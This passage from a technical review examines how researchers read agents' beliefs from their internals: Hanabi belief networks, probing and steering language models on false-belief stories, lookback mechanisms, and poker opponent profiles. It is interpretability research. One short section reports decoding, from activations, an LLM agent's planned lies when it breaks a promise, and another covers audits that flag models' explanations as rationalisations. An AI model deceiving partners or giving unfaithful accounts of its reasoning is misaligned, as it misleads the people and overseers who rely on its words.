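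This relationship also suggests what the conventions communicate. The researchers trained some belief networks to predict a card's exact colour and number, and others to predict only its use, such as whether it was playable or safe to discard. With SAD players, the relationship was clearer for the card's use, while with Other-Play players it also appeared for the exact card. Muglich and colleagues infer that SAD hints mainly indicate what to do with a card, and that Other-Play hints help to identify it. This evidence is indirect. A more convincing test would measure how much each hint reduces uncertainty about a card's identity and about its use.

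The researchers also looked inside a belief network trained on SAD games. Its internal codes varied most for which cards a hint had pointed out, the last action, and the number of cards left in the deck. They conclude that the players convey most of their hidden meanings through these features. But a feature's codes can vary without affecting the prediction much, so a better test would be to change one feature and see whether the prediction changes.

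They then trained new players to partner six of the existing ones, with or without the belief network's internal state as an extra input. With seven unfamiliar SAD players as partners, the new players averaged 10.29 without the extra input and 12.36 with it. For Other-Play, the averages were 17.49 and 18.30, and a belief network trained only on SAD games still raised the score to 18.11. Most of the SAD gain over the original 6.26 seems to have come from practising with six partners, and the belief network added about two points. The players given the belief network's state must have used something in it, though not necessarily the network's estimate of each card.

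### Predicting how a partner will read a hint

The player who gives a hint has a further problem, since a good hint depends on what the partner will take it to mean. That requires a second-order belief. An earlier attempt to learn nested beliefs of this kind is Moreno, Hughes and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Recursive Belief States in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. (They count from zero, so their "first-order" beliefs are second-order here.)

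Their method represents a belief by a set of samples drawn from it. A small game shows why one sample is not enough. Player 1 stands in front of two doors, one of which hides a tiger. Each time she listens, there is a 50% chance that the tiger growls, which reveals its door. Player 2 can hear whether it growls but not where, and has to guess whether Player 1 will now open a door or keep listening. A single sample of Player 1's belief is "left" half the time whether or not the tiger growled, so if Player 2 learns from single samples, the growl appears to make no difference. Ten samples all agree after a growl because Player 1 is certain. After silence, the probability that all ten are "left" is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001.

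Agents trained with ten samples solved this game, and agents trained with one failed. In a grid-world version of rock, paper, scissors, agents with second-order beliefs also earned more than agents with only first-order beliefs, but again only with ten samples. The number of samples multiplies with each level of nesting, so deep nesting takes a lot of computation.

Like MetaMind, Moreno and colleagues' method models other agents on the agent itself. During training, an agent estimates what another player believes by running its own network on that player's history. This would be more of a problem in Hanabi. If Alice uses "green" as a cue for the rightmost card and Bob does not share that convention, she would attribute to him a belief he never formed. Moreno and colleagues did not test the method on Hanabi, but they mention it as possible future work.

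### Yōkai, a harder test

Since then, researchers have almost closed the gap between self-play and cross-play in Hanabi, at least for players trained by the same method. *High entropy leads to symmetry-equivariant policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) reports that rewarding players more for varying their actions during training brought the two scores almost level. Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2026), in *The Yōkai Learning Environment*, give the latest two-player scores as 24.48 in self-play and 24.47 in cross-play, and propose a different card game as a harder test.

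In the smaller version of Yōkai, two players try to group nine face-down cards by colour. On each turn, a player looks at two cards in private, moves one card, and then reveals a hint card or places one on the table. A hint can show several colours and does not have to be true. Players can also learn from each other's moves. If Bob knows that a card is blue and Alice moves it next to one she has just looked at, he can infer that the second card is also blue.

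A player may end the game before looking at any cards. Ending early earns many more points if the cards are correctly grouped, but otherwise the team loses. A team that uses every hint correctly and never ends early gets only 4 points. The table shows average scores and how often ending early led to a win, in games where the program kept showing players the cards they had already seen.

| Training method | Self-play score | Cross-play score | Early stops won, self-play | Early stops won, cross-play |
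|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.5 | 1.6 | 92% | 50% |
| High entropy | 7.5 | 4.1 | 99% | 69% |
| Other-Play | 6.6 | 4.8 | 93% | 83% |
| Off-Belief Learning (level 4) | 4.5 | 2.8 | 89% | 78% |

High entropy does best in Hanabi, and Other-Play does worst of the three specialised methods, but here Other-Play had the best cross-play score. Five people playing without the memory aid averaged 5.7 over 25 games.

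Stopping early is a useful measure because it commits the player to the belief that the cards are grouped. When ordinary agents stopped early, this belief was right 92% of the time with familiar partners but only 50% with strangers.

Ruhdorfer and colleagues also trained linear probes to read the colours of the cards from the agents' memory. The probes were less accurate in cross-play, which the researchers take as a sign that beliefs become harder to read with unfamiliar partners. However, they had trained the probes only on self-play games. An unfamiliar partner may put the agent's memory into states that were absent from the probes' training data, and some of the drop in accuracy would then be the probes' error. Testing the probes on cards the agent has seen would help check this, since its beliefs about those cards should depend little on the partner. If accuracy also drops on those cards,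 the probes are probably part of the problem. Training new probes on cross-play games would also help show how much of the drop they cause.

### When the strangers are not so strange

Cross-play between training runs of the same program may be too easy a test. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) built several versions of Other-Play for Yōkai, with different network designs and training settings. Across the 11 versions that played well enough, agents averaged 4.89 with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from another, so network design and training settings hardly mattered for this method and game.

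All those agents still followed the same general method. Chirra and colleagues paired Hanabi agents with a program that plays by H-Group conventions. Agents that had scored about 24 with partners from other training runs scored only 4 to 6 with this program. Their earlier high scores showed that separate runs had produced compatible ways of playing, but not that the agents could understand a partner who played differently.

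Chirra and colleagues had more success with language-model coding agents, which they asked to write programs that would play well with unknown partners. In nine-card Yōkai with the memory aid, programs by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 7.3 and 7.0 in cross-play, against a previous best of 4.8. Without the aid they scored 6.5 and 6.9, above the human average. In Hanabi, both models' programs scored about 20 with the H-Group player when the models had a written description of its conventions. Without it, Fable's scored 14.87.

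Some of these programs also store beliefs about conventions in readable form. In one kitchen game, one agent can see which recipe the customer wants, and its partner has to cook it. The informed agent signals the recipe by where it stands and which way it faces. Fable's program for the cook keeps a table of 17 hypotheses about what these signals mean, including that they mean nothing. After a delivery, it lowers the weight of hypotheses that predicted the wrong recipe relative to those that predicted the right one, then uses the weights to choose the next dish. An inspector could edit the table and see whether the cook changes its choice, as with a worldview in MOSAIC. Chirra and colleagues do not report doing this, but the code shows how the weights are used in the choice.

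In Hanabi, the written programs scored about 21 when playing with one another, compared with about 24 for the best neural networks. Chirra and colleagues suspect that it is hard to write code that updates beliefs over a long game, so they trained neural networks to imitate the programs while also learning from their own games. These networks scored about 24 in cross-play and nearly 22 with the H-Group player, slightly more than that player scores with a copy of itself. But they lack a program's readable variables, so an inspector has to train a probe or test their responses to find out how they interpret a hint.

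## Reading characters' beliefs from a language model's activations

Researchers studying language models have mostly started with a simpler case than Hanabi, where a player's belief depends on what a partner means by a hint. They give the model a short story about a character who is mistaken, then look for the character's belief in the model's activations. The model only reads about the character and has no stake in the outcome, but the right answer is rarely in doubt because the story's writer decides what the character saw.

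### Noor's pitcher of milk

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) used stories from BigToM, a collection of false-belief tests. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a colleague then replaces the oat milk with almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. They ended each version with a statement about which milk the pitcher contains, and labeled separately whether Noor believes the statement and whether it is true.

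| Noor saw the swap | Statement names | Noor believes it | It is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Almond milk | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | Oat milk | No | No |
| No | Almond milk | No | Yes |
| No | Oat milk | Yes | No |

Whether the statement is true depends only on which milk it names. Whether Noor believes it depends on both the milk and what she saw, and neither alone predicts her belief. A linear probe cannot predict her belief by adding up these two features, just as the landmark probes could not compare distances from raw coordinates. If a linear probe does predict it well, the network has probably already combined the two.

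The main model was Mistral-7B-Instruct, which has 7 billion weights and is small by current standards. Each of its layers contains many *attention heads*, components that copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. Zhu and colleagues trained a separate probe on each head's output at the last token. Probes on many heads could predict whether the statement was true. For Noor's belief, probes on most heads did no better than guessing, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy. On some heads, a single probe could also distinguish all four rows of the table.

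These labels describe what a careful reader would conclude, but Mistral's answers often differed from them. When asked what the character believed, it was right in 95% of the stories where the character saw the change but only 33% of those where the character missed it. The best probes were therefore much more accurate than the model's own answers. Perhaps the model inferred Noor's belief but didn't use it when answering. In any case, an inspector who took the probe's output as what the model believed about Noor would often have mispredicted the model's answers.

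### Steering the answers

To find out whether the activations mattered, Zhu and colleagues changed them while the model was answering. For each of the most accurate heads, they replaced the output a with

a′ = a + ασθ,

where θ is a direction taken from the probe's weights, σ is how much the head's activations normally vary along that direction, and α sets the strength. They also ran the test on a second 7-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat. The table shows how often the models answered correctly.

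| Model | Direction added | Character saw the change | Character missed it | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | None | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Mistral | Random | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| Mistral | "Character believes it" | 96% | 30% | 29% |
| Mistral | "Character believes it, but it is false" | 85% | 66% | 58% |
| DeepSeek | None | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| DeepSeek | "Character believes it, but it is false" | 63% | 74% | 38% |

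Pushing Mistral towards "the character believes it" did not help. The researchers suspect that the model's representation of the truth overrode the push. Pushing Mistral in the direction for a belief that conflicts with reality nearly doubled the share of stories it got right in both versions.

DeepSeek's result is less impressive. Steering improved its accuracy on stories where the character missed the change but reduced it on the others, and the share of stories it got right in both versions barely moved. Steering seems to have made DeepSeek more likely to treat characters as mistaken, but not much better at identifying which ones were.

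### Larger models, other wordings and video

In *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024) repeated the probing on 12 models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. Even in the smallest model, a probe could detect with 95% accuracy whether the statement was true. The character's belief was harder to detect. Probes reached about 80% accuracy on Llama-2-13B but only about 60% on Pythia-12B, a model of similar size trained on much less text. Fine-tuning, further training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, raised accuracy by up to 29 percentage points in a 7-billion-parameter model and hardly at all in the largest one.

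When the researchers shuffled the labels, the probes' accuracy fell to chance, so the probes were not just memorising the examples. This control would not have caught the problem that Herrmann and Levinstein found with negations, because shuffling also breaks the link between the labels and a real but irrelevant pattern. Accuracy was low in the early layers, which are closest to the words, and rose in the middle ones, which is more reassuring.

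The probes were also sensitive to wording. They read the character's belief less accurately when Bortoletto and colleagues inserted ten random tokens before the statement. Accuracy also tended to fall when the prompt specified that the statement referred to the end of the story, which the researchers had expected to help. Accuracy on whether the statement was actually true stayed at about 95% or higher. The random tokens may have disrupted the model's representation of Noor's belief, or they may have shifted the activations so that the probe no longer fitted them. Asking the model about Noor's belief in a prompt with the same ten tokens would help distinguish these explanations.

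For steering, they used no probe. They recorded activations for each story followed by a correct completion and by an incorrect one, and averaged the differences:

v = average of [a(story, correct) − a(story, incorrect)].

Adding a multiple of v increased the share of stories for which Llama-2-13B-chat got both versions right from 47% to 91%, so it did more than shift the model towards one answer. The researchers call v a belief vector, but it might partly represent correct completions in general. Testing it on questions that involve no characters would help to show whether it does.

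*LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, 2026) tested whether a model's representation of the truth counts as the model's own belief, using Herrmann and Levinstein's four requirements. In large models, the probes were accurate and steering along them reliably changed behaviour. Coherence was only moderate, but probes trained on varied data worked consistently across subjects. These results are encouraging for reading what a model takes to be true, but beliefs about another agent need to be tested separately.

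*From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) moved the test to video. Its dataset, GridToM, has 1,296 short videos with accompanying text. Two figures move among three rooms, and a figure that closes a door can no longer see what happens on the other side. Probes again found attention heads that separated correct belief statements from incorrect ones. Before steering, LLaVA-Next-Video, a 7-billion-parameter model, got both versions right in 0.8% of pairs. Steering those heads raised this to 22%. Guessing independently on each version would get 25%, so steering mainly stopped the model from giving the same answer to both.

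Li and colleagues' figures for the other model they steered, Qwen2-VL, are inconsistent. They report that after steering it was right on 60.4% of true-belief stories and 97.4% of false-belief stories, but got both versions right in only 31.2% of pairs. If all these figures describe the same pairs, it must have got both versions right in at least 57.8%. The results for GPT-4o, which was not steered, show why tests need both versions. It got every false-belief story right but only 6.2% of the true-belief ones, so it would have had a perfect score on a test with false beliefs alone.

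### How a model retrieves who saw what

Probes show that information about a character's belief is present, but not how the model computes it. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces this computation in Llama-3-70B-Instruct and finds similar results in two other models. In a story in the paper's format, Bob might fill a bottle with beer and Carla might then fill a cup with coffee, with neither able to see what the other does. The model is then asked what Carla believes the cup contains.

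An attention head works by matching. The later token supplies one list of numbers, called a query, and each earlier token supplies another, called a key. The head multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. It copies most from the tokens with the highest totals. In a *lookback*, the model has placed two copies of a label so that they will match. One copy, the *address*, sits beside information that may be useful later, and the other, the *pointer*, sits at the token that needs the information. For the question about Carla, this happens as follows:

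1. The model labels everything by order of appearance. Carla is the second character, the cup is the second object and coffee is the second drink.
2. At the word "coffee", it stores "second character" and "second object" as an address, with "second drink" beside them.
3. When the question arrives, it copies the labels of Carla and the cup to the last token, where they act as a pointer.
4. The pointer matches the address at "coffee", and the model retrieves "second drink". It has not yet retrieved the word.
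5. "Second drink" now acts as a pointer itself. It matches the same label at "coffee", and this time the model retrieves the word and gives it as the answer.

Prakash and colleagues tested the last two steps by taking the last token's activations from another story and copying them into the model's run on the original story, whose answer was "coffee". The other story introduced the characters and objects in the opposite order and used new drinks. Its answer was "tea", the first drink it mentioned. When they copied activations from after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases, because it had already retrieved the word. When they copied activations from layers 34 to 52, the model answered "beer", the first drink in the original story. This is wrong for both stories, but it is the expected result if the copied activations meant "first drink".

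When asked what Bob believes the cup contains, the model should answer "unknown". If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, the correct answer becomes "coffee". The model gives the sentence about what Bob can see its own label, and later tokens use this label to retrieve information about Carla, probably her place in the order of characters. The researchers copied the activations for this sentence from a story where Bob could see Carla into one where he could not. In layers 10 to 23, this changed the model's answer from "unknown" to the drink. In later layers, they also had to change the activations at the question to get this result, as expected if two copies of the label have to match.

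In these stories, Bob may not know what the cup contains, but he never has a false belief about it. So a model could answer every question by tracking just which facts each character knows, the shortcut that Quillien and Taylor-Davies describe. Prakash and colleagues also found the mechanism in BigToM, where characters hold false beliefs, so the shortcut probably isn't the whole explanation.

According to the lookback account, the model may not represent "Bob believes the bottle contains beer" in any single place before the question arrives. It stores the parts of that belief at several tokens and combines them when the question calls for it. A probe that finds nothing may therefore be applied to the wrong token, or applied before the parts have been combined.

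### Alice, a photograph and a Python list

Looking up a label is useful for much more than beliefs. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) argued in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* that the step that detects an outdated belief also has much more general uses. They considered three explanations for how a model passes a false-belief test. It might have memorised stories of this type, have machinery specialised for reasoning about other minds, or use general machinery for keeping track of things.

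Psychologists use photographs to study the same question in people. If someone photographs a room and then moves a chair, the photograph is out of date, just like Sally's belief about her marble, but a photograph isn't a mental state. One region of the human brain responds much more when people reason about false beliefs than when they reason about outdated photographs, and many researchers take this as evidence that the brain has specialised machinery for reasoning about beliefs.

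Sahin and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct matched tasks about beliefs, photographs and computer code:

- Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives away. The owner then moves it to Juniper Lane. Where would Alice go to find it?
- A photographer takes a picture of the truck on Elm Avenue, and the owner then moves it. Where does the photograph show it?
- A Python program creates a list `a`, sets `b = a.copy()`, and then changes an item in `a`. What does `b` contain?

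In all three tasks, something keeps an old value after the world has changed. Each task also has a version where nothing is out of date. In these versions, Alice watches the truck move, the photographer arrives after the move, or the program contains `b = a`, which makes `b` another name for the same list, so `b` changes along with `a`.

To find heads that detect divergence, the researchers needed pairs of prompts that differed in divergence but had the same answer. Suppose that in one story the truck moves from Elm to Juniper and Alice misses it, while in another it moves from Juniper to Elm and she watches. The answer to both is Elm. They copied the output of a single head at the last token from the first story into the second. If that head signals "this belief is out of date", the answer should shift to Juniper, the old location in the second story. The score for each head was

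s = [f′(alternative) − f′(correct)] − [f(alternative) − f(correct)],

where f is the model's score for an answer before the change and f′ is its score afterwards. Each additional point multiplies the odds of the alternative answer, relative to the correct one, by about 2.7.

Each kind of change produced a profile of 1,920 scores, one for each of the model's heads. When only divergence changed, the most important heads were in layers 29 to 35. When only the answer changed, they were in layers 36 to 46. The correlation between the two profiles was 0.21. When both things changed at once, the sum of the two profiles had a correlation of 0.98 with the observed profile, compared with 0.81 and 0.72 for the separate profiles. The model therefore seems to detect divergence and then retrieve the answer, mostly with different heads. A second model, Gemma-2-27B-it, gave similar results.

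The divergence profile for beliefs correlated at 0.76 with the one for photographs and 0.87 with the one for code. The same heads might still have different functions in different tasks, so the researchers also tested whether the signal transfers between tasks. They chose 22 heads that mattered for divergence in the belief task and measured how the heads' average output differed between outdated and current versions of each task. Then they added the difference from one task while the model worked on another. The table gives each effect as a percentage of the effect of the task's own signal.

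| Task being answered | Signal from beliefs | Signal from photographs | Signal from code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 100% | 111% | 75% |
| Photographs | 68% | 100% | 23% |
| Code | 36% | 39% | 100% |

On questions about beliefs, the signal from photographs shifted the model's preference by 23.2 points, slightly more than the 20.9 points for the signal from beliefs. When the researchers shuffled the signals among the heads, the effect stayed within one point of zero. Transfer to the other tasks was weaker, especially from code to photographs, so the tasks only partly share a signal.

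Another test linked the divergence signal to retrieval. When Alice was mistaken, the later heads attended mostly to the old location, but removing the signal made them attend more to the current one. Adding the signal to stories where Alice was right had the opposite effect. Sahin and colleagues suggest that the signal selects either the old value or the current one, and that a lookback then retrieves it.

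Behavioural evidence supports the same conclusion. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) reports that once models have a reliable record of what happened in a story, they have much less difficulty with beliefs than earlier results had suggested. Many apparent failures to understand a character may therefore come from losing track of events.

The case is strong for these tasks, but they are simple, with three story templates that each have a single change and two possible answers. Sahin and colleagues also looked for what the tasks share, so they could have missed heads that matter only for beliefs. They accept that such heads may exist.

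### What a probe labelled "belief" may be detecting

The direction that worked best for Zhu and colleagues represented a false statement that the character believes. Every such case also involves divergence. A researcher could therefore label a probe trained on these stories "Noor is mistaken" when it only detects that something in the story is out of date. One check is to run the same probe on the photograph and code tasks. The label is too narrow if the probe responds there too.

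The difference would matter if, for example, the hospital robots ran on language models and a technician had a probe labelled "A thinks B is mistaken". Suppose A notices that its own map of the building is out of date. If the probe responds to any divergence, the screen will show a belief about B that A does not hold, which is a readout error.

The best reply is that general machinery can still hold a belief about a particular agent. MOSAIC stores its worldviews in ordinary computer memory that could hold any other data, but an entry for robot 3's battery is still a belief about robot 3. The lookback results support this reply, because the model uses the character's label to find the answer, and asking about Bob instead of Carla changes the answer. Sahin and colleagues never asked the model to track two characters' outdated beliefs separately, so their experiment could not show whether the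 divergence signal is tied to a particular character.

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, provide evidence for both sides. They used stories in which, for example, Anna believes a cup is blue when it is red. They found one component of the activations that holds a colour and others, at the end of the question, that select which colour to report. The colour component is general, since an edit trained to change answers about Anna's belief changed answers about reality almost as strongly.

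The selecting components were more specific. Steele and colleagues took one from a story about another object in another colour and inserted it into the question about Anna's cup. The answer switched between blue and red every time, and never to the colour from the other story. Neither the belief component nor the reality component did much when they used it to select the other. Removing the belief component during an ordinary run cut one model's accuracy on belief questions from 96% to zero, so the model relies on it. But they also cite their companion study, which found that the same kind of selection handles fiction, the past and "what if" statements, so it seems to separate belief from reality without being used only for belief.

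The same experiments show that a probe can be perfectly accurate without finding what determines the model's answer. In one model, a linear probe on the colour word identified with perfect accuracy whether the colour came from the clause about belief or the clause about reality. But the part of the activations at that word that controlled the answer did not separate the two. The model made the selection later, at the end of the question.

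A fair test of whether a probe reads characters' beliefs would put several outdated records in the same story. The truck might really be on Juniper Lane, while Bob thinks it is on Elm Avenue, Carla thinks it is on Oak Street, and a photograph shows it at the station. If a researcher edits the activations that seem to represent Bob's belief, only the model's answers about Bob should change. A probe that passed this test could fairly be said to read beliefs, even if every model component it relied on had other uses.

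### From a character to a live partner

The model in these experiments has information that the character lacks. Its input includes the truck's move, so it can compare Alice's belief with the truth. A live agent often can't do this. When robot A wrongly believes that B's battery is at 100%, A has no better figure to compare it with, and nothing inside A marks the belief as out of date. A divergence signal might help reveal that A thinks B is mistaken, which is a second-order belief, but it cannot reveal a mistake that A has not noticed.

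Beliefs are also harder to label in live agents than in a story, where the author decides what Noor believes. A simulator can record B's real battery charge, but a probe trained on that record learns to predict the truth, as the landmark probes did, rather than what A believes. Researchers could instead tell A that B is fully charged, drain B's battery without telling A, and label each moment by the messages A has received. These labels would describe what A ought to believe, but a careless A could still believe something else. Comparing the probe's output with A's stated beliefs and its choices would help to detect such mismatches.

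Stories also give the model little to do with a belief except answer a question. Even then, a model can identify a belief correctly and fail to work out its consequences. In results Zhu and colleagues list for earlier models, GPT-3.5 was right 69% of the time about what a mistaken character believed but only 19% of the time about what the character would do. For GPT-4, the figures were 98% and 81%. Current models may do far better, but it is still easier to test whether a model can predict a character's next move than whether an agent changes its own plans because of what it thinks a partner believes.

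Few published studies appear to have tested these methods on interacting language-model agents. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) trains probes on models playing strategic games and takes the labels from the game. It defines an internal belief as the value a linear probe reads from the activations leading into the choice of action. Those activations are a sensible place to look, but the definition covers any hidden fact a player needs, not only facts about an opponent. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) also combines probes with changes to agents' activations.

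*Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) decodes something closely related, whether an agent intends to break its own promise. It examined 1,261 rounds in which agents with a deceptive persona promised to cooperate. In 25 of them, the agent intended to cooperate, but the game randomly reversed its move. A classifier using the activations separated the planned lies from the honest promises perfectly, scoring 1.00 where 0.5 is chance. A classifier using the prompt's contents scored 0.76, and one using the message text scored 0.65. Twenty-five honest promises is a small sample. The activations also came from the moment of decision, so the classifier may have been reading the move the agent was about to make.

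That classifier could supply the missing ground truth, but it doesn't measure what the partner expected. To measure that, a researcher could train another probe on the partner's activations to predict whether it expects the promise to hold. If the probe indicated trust while the classifier indicated a planned lie, the partner would probably hold a false belief about a live agent. The researcher could then edit that belief and see whether the partner still cooperates.

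## Written profiles of opponents in poker: TriEx

A language-model agent can also write down what it believes about the others, which spares an inspector from training a probe. The result is a stored record, like a MOSAIC worldview, except that the agent fills in the entries using its own judgement. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TriEx*, had six language models keep records of this kind on their poker opponents, then edited the records to see whether the models played differently. (This is not the group behind MetaMind.)

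### What a profile contains

The game was Texas Hold'em. Each player has two private cards and combines them with shared cards, which appear in three stages called the flop, the turn and the river. Players bet before the flop and again after each stage. A player who faces a bet can fold (give up the hand), call (match the bet) or raise.

Before each action, the model writes a sentence or two explaining what it is about to do. It also fills in a short form, where it rates its hand as weak, medium or strong and states how cautiously it is playing, its goal and which opponent's profile influenced its choice. Other language models and fixed rules are later used to audit these records.

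Each profile scores an opponent between 0 and 1 on five traits: risk tolerance, aggressiveness, how often it bluffs, how readily it calls, and how often it stays in until the players show their cards. It also includes one sentence summing up the opponent's style and another giving the reason for the latest change. TriEx includes the current profiles in the prompt for every decision.

After each hand, the model receives statistics on an opponent's play and writes new scores, but TriEx moves each stored score by at most 0.05. Suppose Player 3's stored aggressiveness score is 0.50, and Player 3 has raised in four of the last five hands. The model writes 0.80, and the stored score rises to 0.55. If the model keeps writing 0.80, the stored score reaches 0.80 after six hands in total.

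The limit stops one unusual hand from drastically changing a profile. It also makes the stored scores change smoothly even if the model's assessment changes abruptly. This creates a readout error in the tool: for the first few hands, an inspector would think the model rates Player 3 as milder than it does. Nothing limits the sentence about style, so a profile could describe Player 3 as very aggressive next to a score of 0.55.

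### Five opponents whose style never changes

Language models adapt to each other as they play, so a model's aggressiveness may not have a fixed value. TriEx therefore also seats five simple programs at the tables. One, the "maniac", bets heavily with almost any hand. Each of the other four is either loose (enters many hands) or tight (enters few), and either passive or aggressive. The researchers know each program's strategy but do not tell the models which opponents are programs.

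Even so, no measurement could show whether the maniac's aggressiveness is really 0.8 or 0.9, because nobody has defined the scale. Wang and colleagues compare rankings instead, using Spearman's rank correlation. Rank n opponents once by the model's scores and once by the reference, and let dᵢ be the difference between opponent i's two ranks. Then

ρ = 1 − 6 Σᵢ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)).

With five opponents this is 1 − Σᵢ dᵢ²/20. A perfect ranking gives 1, and a ranking that swaps two neighbours gives 1 − 2/20 = 0.9. The measure does not depend on how far apart the scores are, so a model that scored all five programs between 0.51 and 0.55, in the right order, would get 1 even though it barely distinguished them.

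All six models soon ranked the programs' aggressiveness in much the same way as the reference, but their rankings of risk tolerance did not converge. Wang and colleagues conclude from this that the models use "risk" in different senses. They also tested whether the scores reflected how opponents played, by looking for the behaviour that best matched each model's ranking. For risk tolerance, that behaviour varied from model to model.

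| Model | Behaviour that best matched its risk scores | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Maverick | Entering hands | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | Entering hands | 0.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Folding | −0.9 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | Folding | −0.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Raising | 0.7 |
| Grok-3-Mini | Folding | −0.6 |

The loose-passive program shows how this could happen without any model being wrong. It enters most hands and rarely raises, so its risk tolerance is high if that means putting money into many pots, but low if it means making big bets. The prompt, as printed, has a heading for trait definitions but lists only the traits' names under it, so each model had to supply its own meanings. The researchers' reference ranking must also rest on one meaning of risk tolerance, and a model that used another would look mistaken.

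The table is only weak evidence that the models mean different things by risk tolerance. Five opponents can be ranked in 120 ways, and ten of those have a correlation of at least 0.9, positive or negative, with any given ranking. TriEx also reports only the best match from a set of behaviours. If the set contained eight unrelated behaviours, a model that ranked the opponents at random would have about an even chance of reaching 0.9 with at least one of them. A better test would be to define risk tolerance in the prompt and check whether the models then agree. If they still disagreed, some of them would probably be making errors.

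### Editing one trait

To test whether the profiles affect play, the researchers took decisions from the recorded games, changed one score in the profile and had the model decide again. They turned a score p into

p′ = σ(logit(p) ± 2.5),

where logit(p) is the logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p), and σ turns the result back into a number between 0 and 1. This multiplies or divides the odds by about 12, so 0.50 becomes 0.92 or 0.08. In a real game, the limit of 0.05 per hand would spread a change of that size over nine hands.

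In the main result, the action differed from the one in the original game in 26% of cases after a change to aggressiveness and in 27% after a change to risk tolerance. But language models choose their words partly at random, so the action may differ even if nobody edits the profile. For aggressiveness, the researchers repeated each condition 50 times per model and also reran the decisions with the profiles unchanged. The following figures average their results over the six models and both directions.

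| Comparison | Actions that differed |
|---|---|
| Original game and rerun with edited profile | 25.3% |
| Original game and rerun with unchanged profile | 24.6% |
| Rerun with unchanged profile and rerun with edited profile | 23.2% |

Almost all of the 26% would therefore have happened anyway. Fifty repetitions make the averages more precise, but a difference of less than one percentage point is still small. Comparing two reruns that both used the unchanged profile would also help. If their actions differed in clearly fewer than 23% of cases, the edit would have had an effect after all.

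Wang and colleagues accept that the rates are similar but argue that random variation should have no direction. They report that 89% of the results for aggressiveness and 88% for risk tolerance were consistent with the expected direction. They never define this measure, and readers could easily take it to be the share of changed actions that went the expected way.

The figures for individual models suggest otherwise. When the researchers raised the risk tolerance in DeepSeek's profiles, 25.35% of actions changed and 90.85% were consistent. Those are 72 and 258 out of 284 decisions. No whole number out of 72 comes to 90.85%, so the second figure seems to cover all 284 decisions, including the 212 where the action stayed the same. If those 212 count as consistent, only 46 of the 72 changed actions, or 64%, went the expected way. The same arithmetic fits the other five models. Across all the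 models, and whether risk tolerance was raised or lowered, 531 of 929 changed actions, or 57%, went the expected way. Applying the measure to reruns with unchanged profiles would show how much of that is chance.

Another reason for doubt is that if a belief affects play, raising it and lowering it should push the actions in opposite directions. But DeepSeek folded 5.0 percentage points less often than in the original games when the researchers raised its scores for opponents' aggressiveness, and 4.8 points less often when they lowered them. Something about the reruns may have made it fold less, whatever the profile contained.

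Many poker decisions don't depend on the opponent's style, so we can't yet conclude that the models ignore their profiles. Suppose an opponent bets 50 into a pot of 100, and the model's hand can beat only a bluff. Calling costs 50 and could win 150, so it is profitable if the chance of a bluff is above 50/200, or 25%. A model that raises its estimate of that chance from 10% to 40% should switch from folding to calling, but one with an unbeatable hand should stay in either way. The researchers also changed the score but not the profile's wording, so a model might have read that an opponent was cautious next to a score that indicated the opposite. A fairer test would change the wording and the score together, in decisions as close as the one above.

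### What a profile leaves out

Because TriEx puts the profile into the prompt, even a large effect would show only that the model uses the profile it is given. The model might also represent things about an opponent that don't fit in five scores and a sentence, such as a habit of betting more after a loss, and it could act on them without writing them down.

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* found gaps of this kind. The researchers asked three models for hidden facts about games, such as an opponent's card in a simplified form of poker, and also decoded those facts with linear probes on the models' activations. The probes were more accurate than the models' own answers in four of five tasks. One of those four was estimating an opponent's habits in a repeated game with two choices. A probe on the raw history did nearly as well there, so the result is weak evidence that the model worked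 anything out. In the same kind of game, choosing the best reply to the decoded belief would have earned more than the model's own play about 95% of the time.

Pushing the models' activations towards a different belief about the opponent's habits moved their play towards the expected pattern in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. Adding the decoded beliefs to the prompt changed the models' choices considerably but did not reliably increase their payoffs. So, at least in simpler games, a written belief can strongly affect play without being a good guide to what the model would have done unprompted.

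### Faithful explanations and correct ones

The auditors also scored the explanations that the models wrote before acting. They judged 31% of pre-flop explanations to be likely rationalisations, compared with 61% after the flop, 64% after the turn and 65% after the river. The fixed rules flagged fewer, but the share still rose from 15% to 39%. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that explanations become less faithful as the game becomes more complex.

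Some of the increase at the flop may come from models honestly misjudging their hands. The auditor has to compare the hand strength a model states with a category computed from simulated deals, and score a mismatch at no more than 2 out of 5. If a model mistakes a middling hand for a strong one, writes "strong" and bets accordingly, its explanation is faithful but would still score no more than 2. Judging a hand is probably harder once there are shared cards, so such mistakes could be more common at the flop.

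The fixed rules have a similar weakness. They flagged all 278 high-risk actions as rationalised, compared with 11% of the 2,149 others. The models probably gave honest reasons for at least some of their big raises, so the flags seem to depend more on the bet than on the explanation. To test faithfulness, researchers could change a fact that an explanation cites, such as the size of the pot, and see whether the action changes.

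### Auditing the profiles

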